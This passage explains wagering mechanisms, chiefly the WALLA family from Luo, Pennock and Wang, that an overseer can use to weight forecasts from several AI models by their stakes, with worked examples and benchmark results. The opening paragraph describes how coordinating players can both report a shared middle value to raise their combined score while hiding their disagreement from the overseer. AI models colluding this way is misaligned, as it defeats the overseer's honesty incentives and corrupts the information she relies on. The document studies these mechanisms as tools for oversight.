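A larger problem for groups of AI systems is that players can cooperate. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that several mechanisms that reward independent players for honesty no longer do so when players can coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal stakes, and their credences are 0.9 and 0.5. If both report 0.7, their combined score rises by 0.08 whether the claim is true or false, at the other players' expense, and Judy sees matching reports from two players who disagree.

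### A stake that measures expected advantage

With an all-or-nothing stake, Judy can't tell whether an agent expects to beat the others by a little or a lot. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, address this with a family of mechanisms called WALLA. An agent that stakes w receives

w(s − b − cw),

where s is its own score, b is now a baseline score calculated from the other agents' forecasts, and c is a constant that makes large stakes more expensive. If the agent expects to beat the baseline by A, its expected payout is wA − cw². The best stake is therefore A/(2c) if A is positive, and zero otherwise. The overseer combines the forecasts, using the stakes as weights.

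In the experiments c was 1/2, so the best stake was A. Suppose Alice is 99% sure of a claim, and so is everyone else. She expects the same score as the others, so A is zero and she stakes nothing. Now suppose she has seen evidence that makes the claim 50% likely, while the others haven't seen it and all say 95%. She expects to score 0.75 and expects the others to score about 0.55, so she stakes 0.20. The size of a stake therefore doesn't show whether an agent is sure of the claim or doubts it.

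An agent's suspicion that another agent knows the answer also affects its stake. Suppose Alice's credence is 0.9 and the only other agent either knows the answer or reports 0.5. Alice expects to score 0.91, so she stakes nothing if she thinks the other agent is more than 64% likely to know the answer.

An agent may stake nothing even when it has useful information. Suppose two agents start from even odds and each run an independent test that is right 80% of the time. Each expects the other to score as well as it does, so neither should stake anything. But if both tests favour the claim, the combined evidence supports a probability of 94%. The stakes can't be used to compute a weighted average of the two forecasts, because both are zero.

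An agent that stakes nothing also gets no reward for an honest forecast, since its payout is zero whatever it reports. With any positive stake, an agent acting alone does best by reporting its true credence, even if seeing the others' forecasts would change its mind. Judy could therefore require every agent to stake a small amount and compensate those who expect to lose.

Luo and colleagues propose two baselines. WALLA I averages the other agents' scores, while WALLA II averages their forecasts and scores the result. Both give larger stakes more weight. Suppose two agents with equal stakes forecast 0.2 and 0.8. Their average score is 0.66 whatever the outcome. Under WALLA I, a third agent with no information can report 0.5, score 0.75 and make a guaranteed profit with a small stake. WALLA II prevents this because the average forecast is also 0.5 and so also scores 0.75.

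A different flaw in WALLA II is that an agent can gain when a competitor's forecast improves. Suppose Alice's credence is 0.5, one agent forecasts 1 with a stake of 1, and another forecasts 0 with a stake of 2. The stake-weighted average forecast is 1/3. If the first agent changes its forecast to 0.5, which Alice considers an improvement, the average falls to 1/6, further from her credence. Her expected advantage rises from 0.03 to 0.11.

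The payouts no longer add up to zero, so the overseer may have to cover a deficit. With the settings used in the experiments, the deficit is at most 0.5 points per question, regardless of how many agents take part or how much they stake. A higher c lowers this limit but also makes the agents stake less.

### How WALLA performed

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of which specialised in medicine. They gave each model a small separate network that read the model's internal state and set its stake. They trained only these networks, using the results of past bets.

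They compared WALLA with seven other ways of combining forecasts. The simplest gave every model equal weight. Two others used each model's confidence or how predictable it found the input text, and three used a trained router to weight the models. The seventh was a central network that could see the internal states of all the models. The table gives the accuracy of four of the methods when they combined four forecasts:

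| Test | Equal weights | Weighted by confidence | WALLA I | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model; one has a relevant research abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Different models; medical exam questions | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Different models; general knowledge | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| Different models; one has a relevant abstract, another an irrelevant one | 74.6% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

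WALLA nearly matched the central network without needing access to every model's internal state. In the first test, the copies without an abstract staked close to zero. On the general knowledge questions, however, the best single model was right 87.2% of the time, so combining the forecasts did not improve the results.

Another test, BayesX, separates knowledge from confidence. Each question starts with a probability of 10% or 90%, and only one copy of the model sees further evidence, which can move the correct answer closer to 50%. The best-informed copy is therefore often the least certain. With four copies, weighting by confidence always gave the informed copy the least weight, and the combined forecast was off by 44 percentage points on average. WALLA always gave it the most weight, with an average error of 9 points. With twelve copies, WALLA's error rose to 24 points because the other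 eleven copies' small stakes added up, although the informed copy still had the largest stake.

An overseer who treated a low stake as a sign of doubt would have misread these copies. The uninformed ones gave confident forecasts but staked little, because they had no advantage over the others.

On the general knowledge questions, all four models' stakes lost points on average, although for two of them the loss could have been due to chance. The training method probably contributed, because it taught each network to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is never below zero. Suppose a model's score is equally likely to be 0.3 above the baseline or 0.3 below it. The best stake beforehand is zero, but the best stakes in hindsight are 0.3 and zero, so the network learns to stake the average, 0.15, and loses about 0.01 points per question. Luo and colleagues acknowledge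 that their method encourages models to keep taking part.

Overconfident models tend to stake too much. When Luo and colleagues corrected the probabilities of Gemma 2, one of the weaker models on the medical exam questions, it staked less and its average loss fell by about half. Correcting the probabilities of all four models raised the accuracy of their combined forecast from 81.2% to 82.5%.

The training also depends on questions with known answers, and an overseer may not have those answers for the claims she most needs to check. The experiments did not test whether the models would collude. Because separate networks set the stakes, the results also don't show how a language model would behave if it had to choose its own stakes. Luo and colleagues suggest testing next whether proprietary models can learn through prompting to estimate and report their own advantage.
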